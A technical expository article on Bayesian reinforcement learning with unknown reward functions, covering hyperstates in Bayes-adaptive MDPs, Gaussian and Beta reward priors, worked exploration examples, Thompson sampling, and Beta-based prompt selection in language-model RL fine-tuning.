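# Priors over unknown reward functions in Bayesian reinforcement learning

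## How an unknown reward function enters a Bayes-adaptive MDP

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) is a model from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. It describes an agent that must act in an environment while still learning how that environment works. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible environments, updates it after every step, and chooses actions by taking future updates into account. Most authors assume that the agent knows the rewards and is uncertain only about how actions change the state of the environment. Dropping that assumption adds just one symbol to the notation, but it also requires a prior over rewards, which is harder to choose than the small change in notation suggests.

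### Decisions, values and beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution of rewards for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards that the agent collects by starting there and following the rule. The best achievable value, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

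V*(s) = max over a of [ r̄(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The sum runs over next states, and r̄(s, a) is the mean reward. An agent that knows P and r̄ can solve the equation by computation alone. The equation depends on the rewards only through their mean, so two actions with the same mean and the same transitions are interchangeable, even if one always gives a reward of 5 and the other gives 0 or 10 with equal probability.

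An agent that does not know P or r̄ has to learn them from experience. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, explained that an agent can get stuck if it averages what it has seen and takes the action that looks best, because the averages are not the true means. If a good action's first outcomes are poor by chance, the agent stops taking it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The exploration problem is to weigh the reward the agent gives up now by taking an action that looks inferior against the extra reward it may earn later.

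The Bayesian approach begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before any data are observed. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each candidate value by the probability of the observed data under that value, then rescales the result to integrate to one. This gives the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation. For most combinations of prior and data, the rescaling requires a difficult integral. A conjugate prior avoids it because the posterior stays in the same family of distributions, so learning only changes a few parameters.

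Some popular priors are improper, meaning that their density has infinite total mass, like a uniform density on all positive numbers. Such a prior can still give a proper posterior. If rewards are Gaussian with known standard deviation σ and the prior on their mean is flat over the whole real line, the posterior after one reward r is a Gaussian centred on r. With other unknowns, the posterior may still be improper after one observation, or after any number of them. This matters more for planning than for estimation, because planning requires a forecast of the next reward and an improper belief does not provide one. The expectations in the equations below are therefore undefined until there is enough data to make the posterior proper.

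### The hyperstate

A BAMDP turns the learning problem into a planning problem by enlarging the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), gives the standard version, which goes back to Duff's 2002 work. The enlarged state, called the hyperstate, is the pair (s, φ), where s is the physical state and φ is the parameters of the current belief about transitions. In an environment with finitely many states, φ can be a table of counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. If the counts for some state-action pair are 3 for next state X and 1 for next state Y, the agent predicts X with probability 3/4 and Y with probability 1/4. If it then lands in Y, the counts become 3 and 2.

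The old counts and the observed transition determine the new counts. The hyperstate therefore has the Markov property, and the enlarged process is itself an MDP whose rules the agent knows completely. An optimal policy for this MDP assigns an action to every hyperstate and is called Bayes-optimal. An action that reveals something useful leads to hyperstates of higher value, which raises the value of the action itself, so the policy needs no separate rule for exploration.

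Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, call the exploration dilemma a pathology of non-Bayesian methods. That is fair mathematically, but a Bayes-optimal policy is optimal on average over the prior, so it can be a bad policy if the prior is bad. Even with a good prior, an agent can lose reward while it learns. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent survey, gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The best learner brakes a few times early on to find out how slippery the track is, and loses time that a fully informed driver would have saved.

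Up to this point Ghavamzadeh and colleagues assume a known reward function. To drop the assumption they extend the hyperstate to (s, φ, ϑ), where ϑ holds the belief about the rewards. What ϑ consists of depends on the reward model; it may be a pair of counts, a longer list of counts, or the parameters of a joint distribution over a mean and a spread. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, φ, ϑ) = max over a of E[ r + γ V(s′, φ′, ϑ′) ]

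with the expectation over everything the agent does not yet know, which here means both the reward r and the next state s′.

In hyperstate (s, φ, ϑ), the agent takes action a and observes a reward r and a next state s′. It adds one to the count for (s, a, s′), which gives φ′. It then uses Bayes' rule to reweight each candidate reward distribution for (s, a) by how probable that distribution made r, which gives ϑ′. Under the usual assumptions, its beliefs about all other pairs stay the same. The agent then chooses its next action in hyperstate (s′, φ′, ϑ′).

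Written out in full, the equation shows where the reward has gone:

V(s, φ, ϑ) = max over a of [ r̄(s, a; ϑ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a; φ) ∫ p(r | s, a; ϑ) V(s′, φ′, ϑ′) dr ]

Here r̄(s, a; ϑ) is the mean reward under the current belief, and p(r | s, a; ϑ) is the predictive distribution of the next reward, averaged over the reward distributions that the belief still allows. The reward now appears twice, as a payoff in r̄ and as evidence inside the integral, where it determines ϑ′ and so affects every later choice. If the reward function is known, ϑ′ always equals ϑ, so the integral over rewards has no effect and the equation reduces to the standard Bellman equation.

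The notation in the literature sometimes omits the average over rewards. The Bellman equation in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2012; the paper dates from 2010) sums only over next states, although the agent updates its belief on both the next state and the reward. Because the new belief depends on the reward r, the equation should also average over r. Fellows and colleagues use the agent's whole history of states, actions and rewards in place of the belief, and take the expectation over reward and next state jointly, which is correct for any reward model.

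### The usual assumptions about rewards

An arbitrary belief over all possible reward functions would be impossible to store, but three assumptions common to most of the literature reduce it to a small table. These are that the agent observes the reward after every action, that the rewards of different state-action pairs are independent in the prior, and that the reward does not depend on the next state given the current state and action.

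ϑ can change only because the agent observes its rewards. If the agent collected rewards without seeing them, an action with an unknown payoff would still have a mean under the prior, but trying it would reveal nothing.

Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) give an early and clear statement of independence across state-action pairs in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, a 1999 paper that was posted later. They record each step as a tuple of state, action, reward and next state, and write its probability under a candidate MDP as the transition probability times the reward probability. Their prior is a product with one factor for the transitions and one for the rewards of each state-action pair. They prove that the posterior keeps this form after any amount of data. Inference therefore splits into many small problems, each of which can have its own conjugate prior.

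Under this independence assumption, experience with one state-action pair never informs the agent about another. An agent that has found forty squares of a floor to be worthless has still learned nothing about the forty-first. Sorg and colleagues drop the assumption and note that under a correlated prior, a single sample can determine the rewards of pairs the agent has never tried. The Bellman equation still applies, but ϑ is no longer a table of separate entries.

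The assumption about the next state is the one most likely to be false in practice. Strens adopts it but warns that it fails for models that attach rewards to states, which need a different formulation. The Chain problem, a standard five-state test that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace to the same paper, shows the problem. Its better action moves the agent to the right with probability 0.8 and returns it to the start with probability 0.2. At the far end of the chain, a successful move earns a reward of 10 and a slip earns 2. The reward for that state and action therefore has mean 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 and standard deviation 3.2. All of that spread comes from the transition, so an agent that conditioned on the next state would see no noise in the reward.

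A reward model that ignores the next state still has the correct mean, so the value of a known MDP does not change. But it makes a deterministic reward look noisy, and the agent then needs many more samples to estimate the mean. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) lets the reward depend on the next state and updates the agent's joint belief twice per step. The agent first updates on s′, uses the result to predict r, and updates again after observing r. Under the usual assumptions, the update on s′ does not change the reward belief, and the order of the updates does not matter.

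Two further conditions often go unstated. The first is that the reward distributions stay fixed over time, so old data remain valid. The second is that rewards are bounded, which much of the theory assumes and which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues include in their formal definition of an MDP. A Gaussian reward model violates the second condition because it gives some probability to arbitrarily large rewards. The values in the Bellman equation remain finite as long as the mean rewards are bounded, but theorems that rely on a largest possible reward no longer apply directly.

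### A certain action and an uncertain one

A small example shows what the extra term does. There is one state, and the agent chooses twice, with no discounting. Action A always gives a reward of 0.6. Action B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns each possibility a probability of one half.

Taking A twice gives 1.2. If the agent tries B first, it expects 0.5 from that step, and afterwards it knows which kind of action B is. If B paid 1, the agent takes B again and gets another 1. If B paid 0, it switches to A and gets 0.6. The total is

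0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3

so the agent should begin with the action that has the lower mean. A fully informed agent would expect 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.6. The missing 0.3 is the price of finding out: half the time, the learner gives up 0.6 on its first step.

Suppose the agent plans as if B's unknown reward were equal to its mean, 0.5. B then looks worse than A at every step, so the agent takes A twice. It would keep taking A however many choices it had, because A reveals nothing about B and the agent's belief never changes. Sorg and colleagues describe the general form of this shortcut, planning in the "mean MDP", where the agent updates its belief after each real step but holds it fixed while planning. The shortcut takes little computation, and many algorithms start from it and add a correction, without which the plan would ignore the value of learning.

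How much it misses depends on the horizon. With H choices ahead, taking A throughout gives 0.6H, while trying B first gives 0.5 + 0.8 × (H − 1). Trying B first therefore changes the total by 0.2H − 0.3, which is a loss of 0.1 with one choice left, a gain of 0.1 with two, and a gain of 1.7 with ten.

The prior matters just as much. Let q be the probability that B is the good kind. Trying B first is worth it when q is at least 3/(3 + 2H), which is about 0.43 for two choices and 0.13 for ten. If q starts below the threshold, a Bayes-optimal agent takes A every time, so it never sees a reward from B and never discovers whether its prior was wrong.

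Dearden and colleagues point out that information is valuable only if it can change what the agent does. Here it changes the second choice if B turns out to give a reward of 1, which happens half the time and raises the second reward by 0.4. The information is therefore worth 0.2. Trying B first gives up 0.1 in expected reward compared with the safe action, so the net gain is 0.1, the difference between 1.3 and 1.2. If A gave a reward of 1 for certain, the agent would be just as uncertain about B, but that uncertainty would not reduce its expected reward.

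### How unknown rewards enlarge the planning tree

To compute the value of a hyperstate exactly, a planner has to evaluate every hyperstate reachable from it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|ᵗ reachable hyperstates after t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states, when the rewards are known and any state can follow any other. With five states, there are 625 after four steps. If each reward can take three values that the agent cannot predict, every branch splits in three and the count rises to 15⁴ = 50,625. These figures omit the agent's choice of actions, and including it multiplies them further.

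A reward with a known distribution causes no such split, even if it is random. The agent may be unable to predict whether it will get 0 or 10, but if it knows the odds, neither outcome changes its beliefs, and the planner can replace the two branches with their mean. Uncertainty about the distribution prevents this. When each state-action pair always gives the same reward, the extra branching is mild, because the agent needs to sample each pair only once. Sorg and colleagues state this one-sample result as a lemma for deterministic worlds. The example above is such a world, and its tree splits once.

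When rewards are real-valued, there are as many possible beliefs after a single step as there are real numbers, so no finite tree can contain them all. With a conjugate prior, each update takes little computation and ϑ consists of only a few numbers, but those numbers can still take a continuum of values. Merging histories that lead to the same belief doesn't help much either. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, tried replacing full histories with unordered transition counts, which reduces the number of hyperstates considerably, but found only a marginal improvement in their search algorithm. In practice, a planner samples rewards or uses the mean MDP with some added incentive to explore.

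### Why most authors take the rewards as known

The survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues gives the standard reason, which is that in many domains the dynamics are hard to model in advance, whereas a designer sets the reward function from knowledge of the task. In their running example, an online shop that suggests products to its customers knows its profit on each sale but has to learn how customers respond.

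Convenience is another reason to treat rewards as known. Guez and colleagues place their prior on the dynamics alone and keep the reward function from the original MDP. Ross and Pineau (2012) assume known rewards in *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains*, a paper from 2008. They say their work "extends trivially" to unknown rewards, which they leave out for simplicity. The bookkeeping is indeed trivial, since one adds ϑ to the hyperstate and updates it alongside φ, but choosing a reward model and prior is harder. Transitions between finitely many states have a natural family of distributions with a natural conjugate prior, while real-valued rewards have neither. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues extend the hyperstate in one sentence, then call the choice of prior "the next challenge".

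If a reward can take only finitely many values, one can write the value into the next state, which turns an unknown reward distribution into an unknown transition distribution. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) uses a similar approach in a method for training language models on many sampled attempts at each question. The unknown is the probability that an attempt at a given question succeeds. The belief about it starts uniform, and the running parameters for successes and failures make up the state of the BAMDP. Formally, the success probability is a transition parameter, even though a reader might naturally think of success as the reward. The standard theory therefore covers it without any mention of unknown rewards. This approach does not work for real-valued rewards, because a table of counts would need a separate entry for every real number.

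Some recent papers treat only the dynamics as uncertain. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a belief over the dynamics alone and adds a reward for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), which is about learning from a fixed set of past data, likewise treats only the transitions as random. Other papers include unknown rewards in the definition but make little use of them. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the belief covers "the unknown transition and/or reward function", but the objective is the probability of satisfying a logical specification that the agent has from the start. The paper's definition of Bayes-optimality also refers only to unknown transitions.

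Fewer papers treat unknown rewards as a substantial problem. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, put a prior on both transitions and rewards, measure the agent's uncertainty about each, and combine the two measures into an incentive to explore. You and Kurniawati keep a joint belief over transition and reward parameters and update it exactly, using features that a neural network learns from related tasks. Their method had the highest aggregate score among those they compared on simulated locomotion and robot manipulation. *VariBASed* (2026) allows uncertainty about either function, but notes that tracking the belief exactly is usually intractable and that it requires both a known form for the reward density and a reasonable prior. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, list unknown reward among six "complex problem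 variants" of reinforcement learning, alongside partial observability and multi-agent problems, a description that seems more accurate than "trivial".

### Why the spread matters when only the mean counts

The two-step problem shows why ϑ has to contain more than a belief about the mean of each reward, even though the agents in all this work maximise expected reward. In a known MDP, the spread of the rewards would be irrelevant to them.

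If action B instead gave a reward of 1 or 0 on a fair coin toss each time, and the agent knew this, its forecast for the first reward from B would still be 1 or 0 with equal probability. But the first reward would have no bearing on later ones, so trying B first would give an expected total of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is worse than taking A twice. In the original problem, all the uncertainty was about B's mean, and one reward removed it. Now the mean is known, and the uncertainty is about individual rewards, which no amount of data can reduce. Fellows and colleagues use the common terms, epistemic for uncertainty that data can remove and aleatoric for randomness in the environment. A forecast of the next reward mixes the two, but the planner has to separate them because only epistemic uncertainty is worth giving up reward to reduce.

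Most problems lie between these extremes. Let B have a true mean of either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and add Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ to each of its rewards. One reward from B then shifts the agent's belief without settling it. If the first reward is r, the odds that B's mean is 1 become exp((r − ½)/σ²) to 1, and the agent should take B again when those odds exceed 3 to 2. Averaging over the possible rewards gives the following totals, compared with 1.2 from taking A twice.

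| σ of B's rewards | Expected total if B comes first | Better first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | B |
| 1 | 1.15 | A |
| 2 | 1.11 | A |

The mean of B and the uncertainty about that mean are the same in every row. Only the noise σ differs, and changing it reverses the decision near σ = 0.61. Even an agent whose objective depends only on the mean needs to know σ, because σ determines how far one reward should move its estimate of that mean.

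The same holds with more data. For a given σ, Strens gives the posterior for the mean of a Gaussian reward as a Gaussian around the observed average x̄ with variance σ²/n, where n is the number of rewards seen. Suppose four rewards from B average 0.5, and a rival action always gives 0.6. If σ is 0.1, the posterior for B's mean has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the chance that B is the better action is about 2 per cent. If σ is 2, the posterior has a standard deviation of 1, and the chance is 46 per cent. The agent can therefore drop B with little regret when σ is 0.1, but it has learned very little from the same average when σ is 2.

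An agent rarely knows σ in advance, so it has to infer the spread from the same few rewards it uses to infer the mean, and a mistake about one leads to a mistake about the other. For example, an agent might assume that σ is practically zero in the noisy version of the problem when it is actually 1. The agent tries B, as the first row of the table recommends, and then treats whichever possible mean is closer to that one reward as certain. If B is the good kind, its first reward still falls below ½ about 31 per cent of the time, in which case the agent never tries B again because it believes it has nothing left to learn. The loss is small over two steps, but over a thousand the agent loses 0.4 in expected reward at nearly every step.

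The simplest way to avoid inferring σ is to assume a fixed value, and much practical work does so. You and Kurniawati compare their method, which infers the noise along with everything else, with earlier models of the same kind that fix it, and report that fixing it causes errors in predicting both transitions and rewards. Inferring σ removes the need to guess its value but requires a prior on σ.

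## Binary rewards: the Beta prior

If every reward is either 0 or 1, each state-action pair can be modeled as giving a reward of 1 with some unknown probability p and 0 otherwise, independently each time. This is the Bernoulli model. Its only parameter is p, so the agent needs no separate prior on σ. The model suits outcomes such as whether a drug cures a patient or whether a visitor clicks an advertisement, and after rescaling it covers any two known reward values. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call it by far the most common reward model for bandit problems, in which there is a single state and the agent only has to find the action with the highest expected reward.

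### Updating the belief

The conjugate prior for p is the Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density for p between 0 and 1 is

f(p) = [Γ(a + b) / (Γ(a) Γ(b))] × p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The factor in square brackets, built from the gamma function Γ, makes the density integrate to one. A reward of 1 has probability p, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by p and raises the first exponent by one. A reward of 0 multiplies it by 1 − p and raises the second. The whole update is therefore

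- after a reward of 1, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + 1, b);
- after a reward of 0, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + 1).

The reward part of the hyperstate, ϑ, needs only the pair (a, b) for each state-action pair. The mean and variance of the belief about p are

mean = a / (a + b)  and  variance = ab / [(a + b)² (a + b + 1)]

The mean is also the agent's probability that the next reward will be 1, so the Bellman equation uses it both as the expected reward and to weight the two possible outcomes. Each reward splits the planning tree in two, but the order of the rewards doesn't affect the agent's belief, so n tries of one action can lead to only n + 1 different beliefs about it.

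After n rewards, of which S are ones, the posterior mean is (a + S)/(a + b + n). This is the average the agent would compute if it had also seen a ones and b zeros before it started. The ratio of a to b sets the initial guess, and the sum a + b sets how much real data it takes to move that guess. Neither a nor b needs to be a whole number.

Beta(0, 0), which is meant to express complete ignorance by imagining no observations, is an improper prior. After a first reward of 1 it becomes Beta(1, 0), which is still improper, with infinite mass near p = 1. It stays improper until the agent has seen both a 1 and a 0, which never happens if the action always gives a reward of 1. Any positive a and b, however small, make the prior and every posterior proper.

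### Three priors with the same mean

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution and the usual default. Beta(1/2, 1/2), the Jeffreys prior, is U-shaped. It gives a probability of 41 per cent to values of p below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20 per cent under the uniform prior. Beta(10, 10) is concentrated around one half and gives those extremes almost no probability. An agent with any of the three priors expects an average reward of 0.5 from an untried action, but three rewards of 1 in a row raise the estimate to 0.875 under Beta(1/2, 1/2), 0.8 under the uniform prior and only 0.565 under Beta(10, 10).

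The differences shrink as data accumulate. If 70 of the first 100 rewards are ones, the three estimates are 0.698, 0.696 and 0.667. The choice of prior therefore matters little for an agent that estimates p from a fixed stream of data, but it remains important for an agent that chooses its own data, because the prior affects whether that agent collects any.

### When the prior makes exploring worthwhile

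Suppose the agent chooses an action twice, with no discounting. A known action gives an average reward of q. An unknown action gives a reward of 1 with probability p, and the agent's prior on p is Beta(a, a).

If q is below one half, the unknown action already looks better, so the agent should choose it. In the remaining case, q is at least one half. The agent learns nothing about the unknown action by choosing the known one, so if it starts with the known action, it does best to stay with it, for an expected total reward of 2q.

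If the agent tries the unknown action first, it expects 1/2 from that step. Half the time the reward is 1, the belief becomes Beta(a + 1, a), and the estimate of p rises to

h = (a + 1) / (2a + 1)

The other half of the time the reward is 0, the estimate falls to 1 − h, and the agent switches to the known action. As long as q is no larger than h, the expected total is

1/2 + h/2 + q/2

This exceeds 2q when 1 + h is greater than 3q, so trying the unknown action first is worth it when

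q < (1 + h) / 3

The bound is never above h, so the assumption that q is no larger than h holds wherever it matters. (If q were above h, no single reward could change the second choice.)

With a uniform prior, for example, h = 2/3 and the bound is 5/9, or about 0.556. If q = 0.55, exploring gives an expected total reward of 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.275 = 1.108, compared with 1.10 for taking the known action twice. If q = 0.56, the totals are 1.113 and 1.12, so the agent should take the known action both times.

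The same reasoning with three choices gives the last column of this table.

| Prior | Standard deviation of p | Estimate after one reward of 1 | Explore if q is below (two choices) | Explore if q is below (three choices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.354 | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.633 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.289 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.591 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.109 | 0.524 | 0.508 | 0.514 |

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), are both common ways to express ignorance about p, the unknown action's probability of reward, and both give the first reward a probability of 1/2. But when an agent has three choices and the known action gives a reward with probability q = 0.6, it tries the unknown action if it starts from the Jeffreys prior and never does if it starts from the uniform prior. Going from two choices to three raises the highest q at which the unknown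 action is worth trying by 0.05 for the Jeffreys prior, but by less than 0.006 for Beta(10, 10), because an agent that is already fairly sure of p gains little from an extra choice.

The two kinds of action B in the earlier two-step problem are limiting cases of this formula. The bound rises to 2/3 as a approaches 0 (the same reward every time) and falls to 1/2 as a grows without limit (the fair coin). The bound equals that problem's known payoff of 0.6 at a = 1/3, so the decision changes there.

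For longer horizons, discounted Bernoulli bandits are among the few learning problems that a planner can solve without searching the whole tree. The solution uses the Gittins index, a number computed for each action from the agent's belief about that action alone; taking the action with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) used the index to find which Beta priors are hardest for a Bayes-optimal agent. It measured regret, the expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action, averaged over the prior. Regret was highest when the two actions had identical priors, and it generally rose as a and b fell. For two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was about Beta(0.8, 0.8), which is close to uniform. Below that point regret must fall again, because when a and b are tiny, a single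 try of an action reveals its reward probability almost exactly. The worst-case parameters were larger with more actions or a discount factor nearer 1, so no single Beta prior is the cautious choice for every problem.

### Why the variance needs no prior of its own

A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Its standard deviation σ therefore peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2 and is zero only when the reward is certain. Since p determines σ, any belief about p implies a belief about σ, and the counts of 1s and 0s update both.

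The Beta model also exactly separates uncertainty about p from the randomness of individual rewards. Under all three priors above, the forecast for the first reward has variance 1/4. Under the uniform prior, 1/12 of that comes from uncertainty about p and 1/6 from the randomness of the reward. Under Beta(1/2, 1/2), each part is 1/8. Under Beta(10, 10), only 1/84 comes from uncertainty about p, which is why one reward changes that agent's estimate of p so little.

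The Beta prior protects the agent from false certainty after a run of identical rewards. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 five times in a row. The sample variance is zero, and an agent that relied on it would conclude that the action always gives 1. An agent that starts from a uniform prior instead has the belief Beta(6, 1), with a mean of 0.857 and a standard deviation of 0.124. It still considers occasional zeros quite likely and will remain unsure of p after any finite run. In a Gaussian model, unlike a Bernoulli one, the mean does not determine the variance, so protection against a lucky run of similar rewards has to come from the prior on σ.

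### Turning bounded rewards into coin tosses

Many rewards are bounded but not binary. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gives a simple way to use the Beta update for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling draws one value of p from each action's posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. In this version, when the agent receives a reward r, it tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability r, then adds one to a for heads or to b for tails.

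If the action's mean reward is μ, the coin comes up heads with probability μ, averaged over the possible rewards. The counts therefore behave as if the action gave a reward of 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, whatever the reward distribution. Any result about Thompson sampling with binary rewards also applies here. Agrawal and Goyal proved that its regret grows only logarithmically with time. For two actions whose means differ by Δ, the expected regret after T steps is at most of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) then showed that the method is asymptotically optimal for binary rewards, which had been an open question since Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for allocating medical treatments.

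These bounds hold for every fixed set of payoffs, even if the algorithm's uniform prior describes them badly. A Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee. In the two-step problem with q = 0.6 and a uniform prior, it never tries the unknown action, whereas Thompson sampling tries it on the first step with probability 0.4.

The coin toss keeps only the mean of the reward and adds noise. A toss has variance μ(1 − μ), which equals the true variance of the reward plus the average of r(1 − r). If an action always gives a reward of 0.6, the true variance is zero and the toss adds 0.24. After 100 tosses, the agent's belief about the mean still has a standard deviation of about 0.05, even though every raw reward was 0.6. If the rewards were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, the tosses would have 72 times their variance, so the agent would need about 72 times as many tosses as raw rewards to estimate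 the mean equally well.

The method also needs known bounds on the reward, and loose bounds add noise. If the agent knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 10, it has to divide each reward by 10 before tossing the coin. For the action that always gives a reward of 0.6, this raises the standard deviation of each toss, measured in the original units, from 0.49 to 2.4.

One could skip the coin toss and add r to a and 1 − r to b. This removes the extra noise from the estimate, but the belief still narrows as if the rewards were coin tosses, and the proof for binary rewards no longer applies without changes. Either way, the agent cannot learn that an action's rewards vary little, so it keeps exploring after the rewards are enough to identify the best action. Experiments would have to show whether this performs worse than learning the variance with a Gaussian model.

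### Two early uses in planning

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues credit the Bernoulli reward model in Bayesian reinforcement learning to two papers, one of which is *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005). Wang, Lizotte and colleagues put priors on both transitions and rewards. Their algorithm grows a partial planning tree from the current belief. At each decision in the tree, it uses Thompson sampling to pick an action to explore, simulates a reward from the belief, and updates the belief as if that reward were real. With a Beta belief, it simulates a reward of 1 with probability a/(a + b) and adds one to the matching count. When the tree is big enough, the algorithm values each leaf at the best mean reward there times the number of choices left, then works back to the root to select the real action.

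Wang and colleagues tested their tree-search algorithm on a bandit with five actions, each giving a reward of 0 or 1, with success probabilities drawn from a Beta prior. They averaged results over 1,000 to 10,000 repeats for horizons of up to 20 steps. Methods that looked ahead collected more reward than methods that didn't, including one that used a similar amount of computation to estimate the value of perfect information. But their algorithm did little better than standard sparse sampling, which expands every action in the tree. It had a clear advantage only in problems with a continuous range of actions and correlated rewards. The experiment is good evidence for planning with a Beta belief, but only weak evidence for their way of growing the tree. It also favours the Bayesian methods, because the success probabilities came from the kind of prior the model assumes.

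The survey's other example, *Using Linear Programming for Bayesian Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Castro and Precup, 2007), samples trajectories from the tree of hyperstates and finds their values by linear programming. It seems to be a poor example of an unknown reward function. Castro's master's thesis, *Bayesian exploration in Markov decision processes* (2007), presents the same algorithm and gives the expected reward for an unknown reward function, but then assumes that the agent knows the function.

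Binary outcomes can still enter through the transitions, as in Castro's test problem with two slot machines. The problem has three states: winning nothing, having won on machine 1 and having won on machine 2. The agent can play either machine or decline to gamble. It knows what each state pays and learns the odds by counting transitions. This is mathematically close to a Beta update, with the uncertainty in φ instead of ϑ. But because the agent keeps separate counts for each state, it has to learn a machine's odds three times, even if they are the same in all three states.

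On this problem, when each tree could contain 45 sampled hyperstates, the linear-programming method earned more reward on average over 30 runs than both Q-learning (a standard method without a Bayesian belief) and the algorithm of Wang and colleagues. The winning version also re-solved the estimated MDP between searches and took about 28 times as long per episode as Wang and colleagues' algorithm.

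### Right-or-wrong rewards in language-model training

Several methods, including the one described earlier for allocating training attempts, keep Beta beliefs while training language models. Typically the model writes several answers to each problem, or prompt, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each answer's score with its group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from and the computation is wasted. A trainer would therefore like to know each prompt's success rate before generating answers to it.

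Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, treat each prompt as a bandit action and keep a Beta distribution over its success rate, usually starting from Beta(1, 1). At each training step, their method, MoPPS, samples a success rate for every candidate prompt from its distribution and trains on the prompts whose samples are closest to 0.5. The aim differs from an ordinary bandit's because the most useful prompt is the one the model gets right about half the time.

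The success rate also drifts as the model improves, so old data go out of date. MoPPS handles this by pulling the counts back towards the prior before adding new ones. With k answers, s of them correct, and a decay factor λ between 0 and 1, the update is

a ← λa + (1 − λ)a₀ + s  and  b ← λb + (1 − λ)b₀ + k − s

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting values. However often a prompt comes up, a + b can never exceed a₀ + b₀ + k/(1 − λ), so the belief never becomes certain.

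In the main mathematics experiment, Qu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured its average accuracy on five sets of test problems. Accuracy was 41.17 per cent before training, 48.57 after training on randomly chosen prompts, and 51.83 after training with MoPPS, which generated the same number of answers as random selection (737,000). Dynamic sampling, which generates answers first and discards the uninformative groups, reached 52.00 but needed 2.93 million answers. With a model of 7 billion parameters, MoPPS again came within 0.25 points of dynamic sampling while generating a quarter as many answers.

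Qu and colleagues also tried an informed prior, setting a₀ and b₀ from the untrained model's results on every prompt. This sped up training, but the final average was 51.67, slightly below the result with a uniform prior. Without updates, training with the informed prior went well at first and then deteriorated because the beliefs no longer matched the changing model, so updating mattered more than a good starting point. Their theoretical guarantee adds little to this evidence because, applied repeatedly, their bound on the error of the estimated success rate settles above 0.5, and a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5.

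*MaPP* (2026) also combines a Beta prior with a discount on old results. *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from Beta(1, 1) and uses the posterior mean to measure how well the model handles a prompt. With no successes, the mean is 0.17 after four failures and 0.10 after eight, whereas the raw success rate is zero in both cases. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) builds its prior from past attempts at each task, counting at most 20 successes and 40 failures so that old evidence can't dominate. Because the limits apply separately, they can distort the mean as well as weaken the prior. A task with 100 past successes and 40 failures would start with a mean of 0.34 instead of 0.71.

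All these beliefs are useful only if the trainer returns to the same prompt, since one prompt's results aren't used to update the belief about another. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) criticises independent estimators for this reason. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports that in a 250-step run with a pool of 37,970 prompts, the average prompt came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times, depending on the batch size. Most Beta(1, 1) beliefs would never be updated in such a run.

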